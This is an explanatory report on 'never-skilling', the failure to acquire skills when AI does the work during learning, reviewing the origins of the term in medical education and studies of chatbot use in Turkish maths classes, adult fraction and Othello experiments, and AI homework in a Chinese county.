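# Never-skilling: learning a skill with AI assistance from the start

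## What never-skilling means and how it differs from losing a skill

Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because artificial intelligence (AI) did the work when the person would have been learning it. Most writing that uses the term comes from medical education and dates from 2025 or later, but the same thing can happen to a pupil learning algebra or a programmer learning to find bugs.

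A junior doctor in the first year on the wards might see a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath and need to write a differential, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. An AI tool has already written a good one. The doctor reads it, agrees with it and orders the obvious tests, and the patient gets the right treatment. The same thing happens with several hundred more patients. Two years later, the doctor has read many differentials but has never written one from scratch. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) likens this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on and having to drive unaided for the first time when it switches off.

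No patient in this story came to harm, and the doctor's work looks fine. *Assisted performance* is how well the doctor does with the AI, and *unassisted performance* is how well the same doctor does without it. Never-skilling concerns only unassisted performance, and two years of good assisted work are very weak evidence about it.

### Three histories of a skill

Two other words usually travel with never-skilling: deskilling and mis-skilling. The easiest way to keep them apart is to follow one person's score over time. Suppose doctors sit a test of diagnosis every few years, without AI, for a maximum of 100 marks. (All the scores here are invented.)

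*Deskilling* is the loss through disuse of a skill a person once had. For example, a consultant who trained before AI tools existed scored 30 as a student and 80 at the end of training. The hospital then bought a system that writes differential diagnoses, and the consultant stopped writing them. Ten years later, the consultant scores 65. On a graph, the scores rise and then fall.

The junior doctor from the ward also scored 30 as a student. After two years of working beside the AI, the doctor scores 33, and after ten years, 35. The score hasn't fallen, because the doctor never gained much skill to lose. In pure never-skilling, scores stay nearly flat over time.

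*Mis-skilling* means learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct practice. It looks healthier than never-skilling or losing a skill because the person does learn. For example, a third doctor might study the answers of a system that tends to mistake heart attacks in women for anxiety. The doctor becomes faster and more confident, but now makes the same mistake with the AI switched off. On a test marked against the AI's answers, the doctor's score might rise from 30 to 90. Marked against the patients' actual conditions, the score would also rise, but the doctor would keep missing heart attacks in women. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, includes biased associations by race or gender among the forms of mis-skilling.

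Real people will seldom fit just one of these definitions exactly. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes all three failures in terms of the illness script, a doctor's mental picture of how a particular disease tends to present. A script may never form, may fade, or may form wrongly, and presumably one doctor could have all three problems at once with three different diseases. Greengrass also suspects that scripts for unfamiliar presentations are the most likely never to form, because doctors get the most AI support on ambiguous cases. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a trainee might diagnose ordinary pneumonia well alone and still fail to recognize it when it looks like something else.

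### Where the terms come from

Later writers disagree about who first used the three terms together. Greengrass credits the gastroenterologist Tyler Berzin and the cardiologist Eric Topol, who wrote about them in *The Lancet*. OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* says they were first named together in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the *New England Journal*, defined the three terms before Berzin and Topol's article appeared. It defines deskilling as "loss of previously acquired skills", never-skilling as "failure to develop essential competencies", and mis-skilling as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour by an AI system's errors or bias. The review was out by 20 August 2025, when UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education*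 (2025) announced it. Boscardin and Gin (2025) included the same three terms on a slide for a webinar on 16 September, *Innovating Med Ed with AI*. Berzin and Topol's article is dated 18 October. Pakenham-Walsh (2025), who coordinates a global health discussion network, posted extracts from it that day, and they list the same three risks with very similar definitions.

So the *New England Journal* review came about two months before the other article. OnlineMedEd's stronger statement, that nobody had done it before, does not follow, because the sentence in the review cites another work. The trio may well be older than both articles.

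The word "essential" in that definition involves a judgement. People have always let tools take over some skills, and few regret it. Boscardin and Gin asked their webinar audience whether doctors still need to memorise the Krebs cycle, the chain of chemical reactions by which cells release energy, in order to apply it. A doctor who never memorises it because software can supply it lacks a skill, but this counts as never-skilling only if the doctor needed that skill. People who argue about a particular case often agree on what the learner cannot do but disagree about whether it is essential.

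In the same month as the *New England Journal* review, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) published *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, which uses the related term *upskilling inhibition* for the loss of opportunities to acquire new or advanced skills, especially among trainees. Medical training, they point out, works by giving novices steadily harder cases and more freedom, and an AI system that keeps supplying the solution can take the hard cases out of that sequence. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, treat upskilling inhibition as another name for never-skilling. The two are close, but upskilling inhibition refers to the lost opportunity to learn a skill, and never-skilling to the failure to acquire it. For example, a trainee who loses the chance to write differentials on the ward may still learn to write them in simulation sessions.

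The fullest account came in 2026, in a Perspective article in *Nature Medicine* by Ke and colleagues, a team led by the data scientist Nan Liu at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. As Quinn reports it, they define never-skilling as a failure to develop foundational clinical reasoning because AI has replaced the mental effort that builds it. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, sets out the processes they propose:

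- Competency acquisition failure: the AI supplies the answers, so the student never has to develop the reasoning.
- Calibration deficit: the student does not learn when to trust an AI output and when to check it by other means.
- Metacognitive erosion: the student cannot step back, watch their own reasoning and notice that they are unsure.

(The word "erosion" fits the last of these awkwardly, since a beginner may have had little such self-monitoring to lose.)

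Ke and colleagues use the term *false proficiency* for work that looks competent but depends on AI. Tsim and colleagues relay the example of a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked. Oakley (2026), in *Never-Skilling*, regards never-skilling as more insidious than deskilling because trainees with AI can look competent until they have to work without it. Quinn puts the responsibility on the training programme, arguing that if students can advance with work that depends on AI, the programme may be producing never-skilled graduates, however conscientious they are.

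### Why good practice scores need not mean learning

False proficiency is consistent with a distinction that Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork drew in a 2015 review between *performance* and *learning*, which teachers and learners often confuse. Performance is what a person can do during practice, with the notes open or the method fresh in mind. Learning is the lasting change, which shows only later, after a delay or on a new kind of problem. Either can improve without the other. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, applies the distinction to AI tools, noting that making practice easier can raise scores on the day without producing the best retention.

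The best-known case is *retrieval practice*, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In experiments that Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke published in 2006, rereading a passage felt more productive to students and led to better scores on a test a few minutes later, but students who had spent the same time trying to recall the passage did better a week later.

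Writing a differential diagnosis is partly retrieval practice, because the trainee has to recall a dozen conditions from two symptoms and an age. Reading the AI's list is much closer to rereading. The trainee recognises every condition on it, but recognising a condition is far easier than recalling it.

Retrieval is an example of what Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork call *desirable difficulties*, conditions that make practice harder and slower but make the learning last longer. Other examples are spacing out sessions and mixing different types of problem. AI assistance tends to remove difficulties whether or not they help people learn, and this is the main theoretical reason to expect never-skilling.

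Plenty of effort teaches nothing, so not everything needs to be hard. Greengrass draws on cognitive load theory, which separates the demands of the problem itself from those created by how it is presented. A doctor who spends ten minutes hunting for a blood result in a badly designed record system learns no medicine from the search, and loses no learning if an AI tool finds the result at once. But Greengrass warns that deciding which information matters, or picking up a line of thought after an interruption, can look like the same kind of wasted effort, even though doctors need those abilities. Trattner similarly argues that learning depends on whether the user performs or rehearses operations that will be useful later, rather than on how much the user does.

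Step-by-step guidance, such as a worked solution, tends to help beginners, but once they know the subject, it stops helping and can get in their way. Educational psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*, and according to Quinn, Ke and colleagues base their argument partly on it.

How much a beginner learns from help probably depends on what it leaves them to do. This would explain why a first-year student may not gain more from AI than a consultant does, even if beginners gain the most from guidance. A worked solution shows the steps to a student who will then attempt the next problem alone, whereas a finished differential diagnosis leaves nothing to attempt. Unlike the student, a consultant who accepts that diagnosis already knows enough to see how the list came about and what might be missing from it.

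The way people use AI therefore matters at least as much as the amount. *Delegation* means having the AI produce the answer, the code or the text. *Tutoring use* means asking it for explanations, hints or feedback while doing the work oneself. The theory predicts never-skilling when beginners delegate, but not when they use AI as a tutor. A good tutor might well add desirable difficulties that a textbook lacks.

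Educators who accept all of this still disagree about when students should start using AI. Liu told Cottingham that students must show they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. At the University of Cincinnati, where Laurah Turner runs the medical school's AI work, students take AI-based exercises from their first year. Turner thinks AI erodes skill when it replaces effort but may build skill when it demands effort. If she is right, a rule about which year students start in would only roughly separate harmful uses from helpful ones.

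### Why never-skilling shows only against a comparison group

Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people's unassisted performance with their own past performance. The colonoscopy study usually cited for deskilling did this, comparing experienced doctors' unassisted detection rates before and after AI arrived. Grover contrasts those doctors with a trainee who performs nearly all early colonoscopies with the detection software running. That trainee has no rate from before AI to compare against, so a low unassisted score might mean that AI prevented the learning, but it might equally mean that the trainee is new or that colonoscopy is difficult.

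Asking trainees to judge their own skill will not help much either. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues in which 157 first-year medical students worked through simulated patients, and 95 to 98 percent overestimated their own performance. A beginner whose work always looks good because AI helped produce it has even less evidence for judging their own skill than those students had.

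The terms researchers search for add to the problem. Natali and colleagues set out to review both deskilling and upskilling inhibition, but the only skill terms in their database search were "deskilling" and related phrases, such as "skills erosion" and "skills decline". The search could have found a paper about people who had never acquired the skill only if the paper also used one of these terms.

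A researcher needs a *comparison group* of people who resemble the AI users in every respect that matters but learned another way, such as by practising alone. Suppose 200 trainees take a diagnosis test without AI and average 40 out of 100. The researcher randomly assigns half of them to practise for six months with an AI that lists the possible diagnoses for each case, while the other half work through the same cases by themselves. Then everyone takes a new test, again without AI.

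| Group (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with AI | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Practised alone | 40 | 65 | +25 |

The first row shows that the AI users gained 15 points, and the second shows that people who did the work themselves gained 25 points from six months of practice. The 10-point difference is the never-skilling, which is skill the AI users never acquired. Testing only the AI users would not have revealed it, and the programme would have looked like a success, because scores rose and quite possibly no trainee got worse. The example also shows that never-skilling comes in degrees, since these trainees made three fifths of the gain that practice without AI produced.

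Scoring below a comparison group is therefore different from getting worse, and Trattner insists on the distinction. He also wants another group that gets no extra practice. Suppose that group's score rises from 40 to 45. The AI users' 55 is then 10 points above that group and 10 points below the group that practised without AI. Whether the AI helped depends on what the trainees would otherwise have done. They learned less with it if they were in a teaching hospital with time set aside for casework, but more if the realistic alternative was no practice.

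The comparison is reliable only if the groups are otherwise similar. If trainees choose whether to use AI, those who are tired or struggling may choose it more often, in which case some of the gap would have existed anyway. Training time also matters, because a 10-point shortfall after half the hours is a different result from the same shortfall after equal hours. A group that practises without AI also becomes harder to recruit once every computer in the building has it.

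Ten points on one test can't be compared directly with ten points on another, so researchers often report such gaps in *standard deviations* (SD). The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from the group's average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). If scores among the trainees who practised alone have an SD of 20 points, the gap in the example is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5 SD. If those scores also follow the usual bell curve, the average AI user would score higher than about 31 percent of the trainees who practised alone, compared with 50 percent for an average member of that group.

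If the SD were 10 points, the same 10-point gap would be 1 SD, and the average AI user would beat only about 16 percent of the people who didn't use AI. A modest difference in marks can therefore be a large effect in SD units when people's scores are very similar. The size of the effect in SDs also doesn't show whether a patient would ever need the missing skill.

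## High-school maths practice with a chatbot in Turkey

In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey practised maths problems either with a chatbot or with only their books and notes, then sat an exam without AI. This kind of comparison can detect never-skilling. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024; final version in *PNAS*, 2025) found that pupils with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than pupils without one, but 17 percent lower in the exam. A second chatbot, which gave hints and withheld answers, raised practice scores far more and made no clear difference to exam scores.

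### How the sessions worked

About fifty classes from the 9th, 10th and 11th grades had four 90-minute sessions each, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's maths. The teacher began each session by reviewing a topic the class had already studied and solving an example or two on the board. The pupils then worked through four or five practice problems and finally took a closed-book exam with the laptops shut.

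Both the practice and the exam counted towards final grades. This gave all pupils a reason to try, but it also gave those with a chatbot a reason to copy its answers during practice, much as marked homework does.

The teachers matched each exam problem to a practice problem that used the same idea. In a 10th-grade session on combinations, for example, pupils practised by working out how many ways 12 people can form 3 teams of 4. In the exam, they had to do the same for 15 people forming 3 teams of 5, called team A, team B and team C. Because these teams have names, swapping the members of two teams makes a new arrangement, so the pupil must leave out the division by 6 that the practice problem needed. A pupil who had followed the practice solution had a fair chance of seeing this, but one who had only copied down the answer, 5,775, had learned nothing that would help.

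The school places pupils in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. They left honours classes out of the main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random. Of the 839 pupils in that analysis, 320 had no AI, 242 had the ordinary chatbot and 277 had the one that gave hints.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, and looked the same on screen. They differed only in their prompts, which were instructions to the model that pupils could not see. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes an example of each prompt. The prompt for the ordinary chatbot, or *plain chat*, contained the problem and told GPT-4 to tutor the pupil through it while carefully following the pupil's instructions. A pupil who typed "What is the answer?" therefore usually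 got the answer.

The *tutor version* had a much longer prompt. It instructed GPT-4 to ask for the pupil's own work first, to give only as much help as the pupil needed to continue, and never to reveal the full solution. Teachers had also supplied the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes they expected and a response to each mistake. In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil said the slope was 2 instead of 2/3, the chatbot was to point out that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

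So the tutor version differed from the plain chat in two ways at once: it held answers back, and it had the right ones.

### Better practice, worse exams

The researchers hired graduate students to mark the work, so that teachers' expectations of their own pupils would not affect the scores. In the table, the row for pupils without AI shows their average score, and the other two rows show that average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.

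| Group | Practice, out of 100 | Exam, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Every percentage in the study is relative to the first row. In practice, pupils with the plain chat scored 13.7 points more, which is 48 percent of 28.4, and pupils with the tutor version scored 36.1 points more, or 127 percent. In the exam, the plain-chat pupils scored 5.4 points less, which is 17 percent of 32.1. That 17 percent is a difference between groups, not a loss of 17 marks out of 100 or a fall from what the same pupils could do before. It equals about 0.2 SD, the unit used in the previous section.

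The loss is probably real, but its size is less certain than the 17 percent figure suggests. In a paper also called *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Donohue and Christensen (2024) of Columbia University re-ran the main analysis on data that Bastani and colleagues had shared. They got the same loss of 5.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 1.0 to 9.8 points, or 3 to 31 percent. The simple comparison of averages that Bastani and colleagues had committed to before the experiment gives a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent. Their other analyses, such as those that add the honours classes or adjust for private tutoring, put the loss between about 4 and 7 points.

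In the re-run, the interval for the tutor version goes from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 2.2. Pupils more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor, but finished the session about as good at maths as the pupils who had worked alone. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the Turkish study, found hints of a gain a week later when AI help was built into practice that pupils had to master before moving on.

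Both chatbots also narrowed the spread of marks during practice, and the plain chat helped pupils with low previous grades the most. Neither chatbot clearly changed the spread in the exam, so a teacher looking only at the practice marks would have been misled into thinking that the weaker pupils were catching up.

### A loss compared with practising alone

Like the invented trainees in the previous section, the pupils who scored lower may not have got worse at anything. The experiment showed that pupils with the plain chat learned less than they would have by working alone with a textbook. It had no group that skipped the practice, so it can't show whether those pupils learned a little from it or nothing.

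Chance decided which classes got which chatbot, so the gap is unlikely to be explained by weaker pupils choosing to use AI. Distraction from laptops, which the classes without AI didn't have, is a more plausible explanation but also seems unlikely, because pupils with the tutor version had the same laptops and did about as well as pupils without them.

It is harder to judge how long the gap lasts, because pupils took the exam in the same session as the practice, too soon to show any delayed benefit like that of retrieval practice. The gap might have widened in the following weeks, or closed as soon as the pupils revised for their next test. Four sessions at one school with a 2023 model are also weak evidence about years of homework with a better model. There are some signs of a wider problem. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found that after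 ChatGPT's release, US college students became less likely to solve word problems correctly in supervised tests, relative to graph problems that are hard to paste into a chatbot.

### Wrong answers or copied answers

The researchers asked the plain GPT-4 chat "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly 51 percent of the time. It used a wrong method in 42 percent of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8 percent.

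The pupils may therefore have been mis-skilled, meaning that they learned wrong methods from the chatbot and used them in the exam. If so, they should have done worst on the exam problems that matched practice problems where the chatbot had used a wrong method. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this. But the chatbot's errors did lower marks on the practice problems themselves, and arithmetic errors lowered them about as much as wrong methods did. Pupils of that age can check arithmetic, so those who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. The researchers concluded that pupils were mostly copying, and that copying caused their lower exam marks.

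That conclusion is probably right, but their own estimates suggest that the chatbot's errors may have contributed to the loss. The estimated exam loss is 3.5 points on problems that the chatbot always got right, and about 5.5 points at the chatbot's average error rates. Taken at face value, up to two points of the loss were associated with the chatbot's mistakes, and the rest had some other cause. Both figures are too imprecise to show whether the mistakes contributed.

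In the same analysis, on problems that the plain chat always solved correctly, the plain chat raised practice marks by an estimated 36 points and the tutor version by 34. So the tutor version's big lead in practice came largely from having the right answers in its prompt. Current models would rarely get school maths wrong, so a pupil who copied from one would probably hand in far better practice work than the Turkish pupils did. The exam loss might shrink a little without the errors, but the copied work would be even worse evidence of what the pupil could do.

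The message logs support the copying explanation. In the first session, 38 percent of pupils' opening messages to the plain chat on each problem just repeated the question, and another 29 percent asked for the answer. By the fourth session the figures were 26 and 36 percent, so experience had made little difference. Pupils with the tutor version started similarly, with 31 percent of opening messages repeating the question. But they soon found that this didn't help, and by the fourth session they most often opened with their own attempt at an answer. They also sent more messages and spent about two minutes longer with the chatbot per session.

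The plain chat's prompt also included a one-line instruction to tutor, along with an instruction to do as the pupil asked, but most pupils still delegated work to it.

### Giving up sooner

Copying might lower pupils' later scores because they miss the practice. It might also make them less willing to struggle with a problem once the quick answers stop. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in three online experiments with US adults. Their assistant was GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. In the fraction experiments, they gave it the solution to every problem in advance, so wrong answers are unlikely to explain those results.

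In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, ranging from 5/6 − 1/3 to sums with three steps. About half, chosen at random, had the assistant in a sidebar for the first 12 problems and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. Everyone did the last three problems alone and could press a button to skip any of them. Participants received the same pay regardless of how many problems they got right.

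People who had used the assistant got 57 percent of the last three problems right and skipped 20 percent. Those who had worked alone throughout got 74 percent right and skipped 11 percent.

The researchers point out a flaw in this first comparison. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to make sure that everyone they analysed could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass that check by using the assistant's answers. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the group without AI and 3 percent of the AI group. The remaining groups were therefore no longer comparable, and the measured gap was probably too big.

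In their second experiment, with 667 new people, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on three easy fraction problems before the assistant appeared and used only that test to decide whom to exclude. This removed about 12 percent of each group. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and took it away when the other group lost the assistant, in case the sudden change of screen alone put people off. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, using practice questions for the SAT, a US college admissions test.

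| Experiment (people analysed) | Correct after AI | Correct without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The improved version, the best of the three, had an effect on accuracy of 0.20 SD, compared with 0.45 SD for the first. This smaller effect happens to match the loss in Turkey. The improved version's difference in skipping could have been due to chance, but the reading experiment found a clear difference.

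A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so the two results overlap. If every extra skipped problem would otherwise have been solved correctly, skipping would explain about half of the lost accuracy in each experiment. This matters for never-skilling because a person who skips a fraction problem may still know how to solve it. These adults had presumably learned fractions at school decades ago. They had about 15 minutes, got no bonus for correct answers and had just lost access to a helpful assistant, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance. The Turkish pupils' exam counted towards their grades, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation for their results.

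Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might persist less. One is that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. The other is that people who never work through a problem alone don't find out that they can.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Sixty-one percent said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 percent said they hadn't used it.

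The people who asked for answers got 65 percent of the final problems right and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints got 76 percent right and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the group without AI (77 and 7 percent). Compared with the easy test at the start, accuracy fell by 11 points among those who asked for answers and rose by 5 among those who asked for hints. This fits the Turkish results, where a chatbot that gave answers caused a loss and one that gave hints did not.

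But people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints, so this comparison calls for caution. Those who had the assistant but didn't use it got 89 percent right, 12 points more than the group without AI. Both groups practised by themselves, so the assistant can hardly have caused that difference. More likely, people who ignore an available source of answers are keener or better at fractions than average, in ways that three easy questions at the start were too crude to detect. People who ask for hints may well differ in the same way from people who ask for answers, and the 11-point gap between them is no bigger than the 12-point gap here.

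One way round the problem is to let people choose whether to use help but vary how tempting it is. Wu, Belem and colleagues did this by charging for help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (August 2026). They had 124 adults, all with degrees, put six objects in order using five logical clues. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help. The other two could press a button to reveal the correct position of one object. Each press cost about 1.5 US cents of their bonus in one group and 2.7 cents in the other. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right.

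Cheaper help led people to request it more often, an average of 6.7 times against 3.3. People with cheaper help also improved less. Between the first and last stages, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without help, 1.66 for those with expensive help, and 1.32 for those with cheap help.

The order is what a never-skilling theory predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only about 40 people, and 33 of the 82 who could buy help never did. Wu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction, and accepted a 10 percent risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5 percent. Neither the difference in requests nor the difference in improvement would have been statistically significant in an ordinary two-sided test at 5 percent. The groups were also equally accurate in the last stage, though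 people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had none.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how long people worked on each puzzle before first asking for help. Those who waited longer improved more. An extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5 percent better accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers later. The number of requests did not predict improvement once they adjusted for people's starting ability. The time before the first request is a more useful measure than how often someone uses AI, because a learner who thinks for two minutes and then asks has done something very different from one who asks at once. However, the link between waiting and improvement is only a correlation, and the statistical support for it is borderline.

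### Whether learners notice

After each exam, the researchers asked pupils how much they had learned in the session and how well they thought they had done. Their answers matter because a pupil who can tell that a chatbot is holding them back could start using it differently.

Pupils with the plain chat gave about the same answers as pupils without AI, although they had scored lower. This is only weak evidence that they misjudged their performance, because they answered on a five-point scale, and scoring five marks lower out of a hundred would barely change the average answer. The evidence is clearer for pupils with the tutor version, who rated their exam performance higher than pupils without AI rated theirs but did not do better. The Wharton business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic about their learning.

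The survey also asked pupils how many minutes of the 30-minute exam they would give up to have AI help during it. Pupils who had used the plain chat offered about two minutes more than pupils without AI, and those who had used the tutor version offered nearly four more. This trade may have been reasonable, since AI would very likely have raised their marks. Their answers suggest that taking an exam without AI hadn't put them off using it.

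*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) found something similar in adults playing the board game Othello. In the study, 111 people finished a half-played game with help from an AI assistant, while 100 others played it without. Both groups then played two more endings alone. The AI users did much better in the first game, averaging 27.3 discs against 21.5. In the later games they were only a quarter of a disc ahead, which could easily be chance. Yet they rated their success in those games higher than the other group did, at 2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale.

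Judging these players by their assisted games would have been an even worse mistake, because among the AI users who finished every game, those who did best with the assistant tended to do worst without it. Players who asked the assistant for moves tended to have more discs in the first game and fewer in the later ones, while those who explained their own thinking to it tended to do better later. The players chose how to talk to the assistant, so those who explained themselves may have been more attentive to begin with. Wu and colleagues found a milder version of this in their puzzles. Forecasts based on middle-stage scores were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who hadn't.

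Still, some people notice that they play worse alone. One Othello player in Li and colleagues' study asked the assistant "Where?!" and then "now?" four times, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. The player narrowly won, with 33 of the 64 discs, and rated the performance 6 out of 7. In the two games without the assistant, the same player averaged 24 discs and gave a rating of 1.

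## Two and a half years of AI homework in a Chinese county

The Turkish pupils sat their exam minutes after practising, so their results can't show what months of AI homework would do. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses up to 30 months of school records from a county in central China, where most pupils chose to start using AI during that time. It estimates that AI use raised homework marks by 18 percent and lowered marks in closed-book exams by 20 percent within six months. The direction of these effects fits the Turkish result, but their size is much harder to believe, and some details of the data are another reason for caution.

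### What the county recorded

In late June 2025, the county's education bureau surveyed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18), or 90 percent of its secondary pupils. The pupils reported the month they first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. Teachers told them beforehand to look up the registration dates in their apps. Almost none had used AI in 2022, but about 80 percent had by June 2025. Popular tools included the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek.

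The bureau also supplied the pupils' marks. Pupils sat closed-book exams in every subject each month and handed in weekly homework through a digital platform, which logged when they opened and submitted each assignment. Grade 9 pupils also took the Zhongkao, the entrance exam for senior high school, and grade 12 pupils took the Gaokao, which alone decides university admission. The records covered only each pupil's current school, so they went back three school years for grades 9 and 12 but one for grades 7 and 10.

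Strömberg and colleagues put all marks on a scale where 100 is the average for pupils who had not yet started using AI, so a loss of 20 percent means a loss of 20 points.

### How difference-in-differences works

The researchers use *difference-in-differences*, which means they calculate how much AI users' scores changed, then subtract the change in non-users' scores over the same months. The method combines two comparisons because each has a weakness on its own. Comparing users with non-users may measure what kind of pupil chooses AI, and comparing the same pupils before and after they start may measure harder exams or a bad year.

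| Invented numbers | February 2024 | September 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in March 2024 | 102 | 83 | −19 |
| Had never used AI by June 2025 | 100 | 98 | −2 |

Here the estimated effect of AI is −19 − (−2) = −17 points. The users' two-point lead in February doesn't affect the estimate, which compares only changes. The calculation also subtracts the two-point fall among the never-users, which might have come from a harder exam.

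The Chinese pupils started in many different months, which makes the design *staggered*. For pupils who started in month g, the estimated effect in a later month t is:

(users' average in month t − users' average in month g − 1) − (never-users' average in month t − never-users' average in month g − 1)

Strömberg and colleagues calculated this for every starting month and every later month, then averaged the results by how long pupils had been using AI. They compared each group of starters only with pupils who never used AI. Simpler versions of the method also compare them with earlier starters, which can distort the result if the earlier starters' scores are still falling.

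The method relies on one large assumption, called *parallel trends*, that without AI the users' average would have changed by the same amount as the never-users'. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups' scores moved together beforehand. In this county, for ten months before pupils started using AI, their average exam scores stayed within about 0.2 percent of the never-users'. The two groups also had similar family incomes and earlier exam scores.

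That is good evidence against a slow decline that began before AI use, but it can't rule out something else that happened at the same time. A pupil whose parents separate in March might stop studying that month and start using a chatbot for homework, and the February scores would show no sign of it.

### Better homework, worse exams

The changes built up over about six months and then levelled off. Homework scores rose by 18 percent, and the time per assignment fell from 64 to about 45 minutes. Monthly exam scores were 20 percent lower, on average, between the sixth and tenth months of use, and 13 percent lower over all the months since pupils started.

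In Turkey the loss appeared within a single session. Strömberg and colleagues think the timing differed because the Turkish chatbot already had the problems loaded, whereas the Chinese pupils had to work out how to get homework answers from a general-purpose app.

Monthly exams mostly test recent lessons, so if the estimates are right, these pupils failed to learn much of the new material that their classmates learned, which is never-skilling. They may also have lost older skills, but monthly exams are a poor way to detect that.

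Homework marks also became misleading. Among AI users whose homework was above average, those with higher homework marks tended to have lower exam marks. A teacher who used homework to find struggling pupils would have picked the wrong ones. The exam results may not have alarmed individual teachers either, since each usually saw results for only one subject, and a fall of this size in a single subject also appeared in about 4 percent of non-users' monthly records.

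### The entrance exams

The study's best-known figures, losses of 24 percent on the Zhongkao and 18 percent on the Gaokao, apply only to pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier. This must be a small group, because AI use stayed low throughout 2023. Across all AI users, the estimated loss was about 7 percent on each exam.

*The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) greatly overstates the damage by reporting the larger figures as a fall in overall student performance. About 78 percent of the pupils who took these exams had used AI, so a 7 percent loss among them would lower the overall average by 5 to 6 percent.

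The finding that the full loss took two years to emerge comes from comparing pupils who started using AI at different times, not from tracking each pupil's entrance-exam scores over two years. The earliest starters did worst in June 2025. The researchers' explanation is that the exam covers several years of lessons, so a pupil who began using AI that January had learned most of the material without it. This makes sense, but early starters may also differ from late starters in other ways. Each pupil has only one entrance-exam score, so earlier scores on that exam can't be used to check for parallel trends.

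If the explanation is right, short experiments will miss much of the harm. Some even find a benefit, as Contractor and Reyes (2026) did in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, but students could do better on one topic after a week and still learn less over two years of habitual use.

### Pupils who still spent the time

Even the fastest non-users generally needed about 50 minutes for an assignment. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished in less than 50 minutes, and half finished in less than 45. These fast pupils got high homework marks, similar to what AI tools score on such questions, but very low exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues call this homework outsourcing, which is delegation in this report's terms.

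The other AI users took between 50 and 65 minutes. They scored higher on homework than non-users who took equally long, so they were probably using AI for it, but the two groups had similar exam scores. Before AI, these users' exam scores had been close to average, so they don't seem to have been unusually strong pupils who could use AI without harm.

Encouragingly, AI use was not associated with much harm among pupils who kept working. But those pupils didn't clearly learn more than non-users. Their higher homework marks came with no matching gain in exams, though a good tutor should produce one. Some may have done the work themselves and then asked AI to check it.

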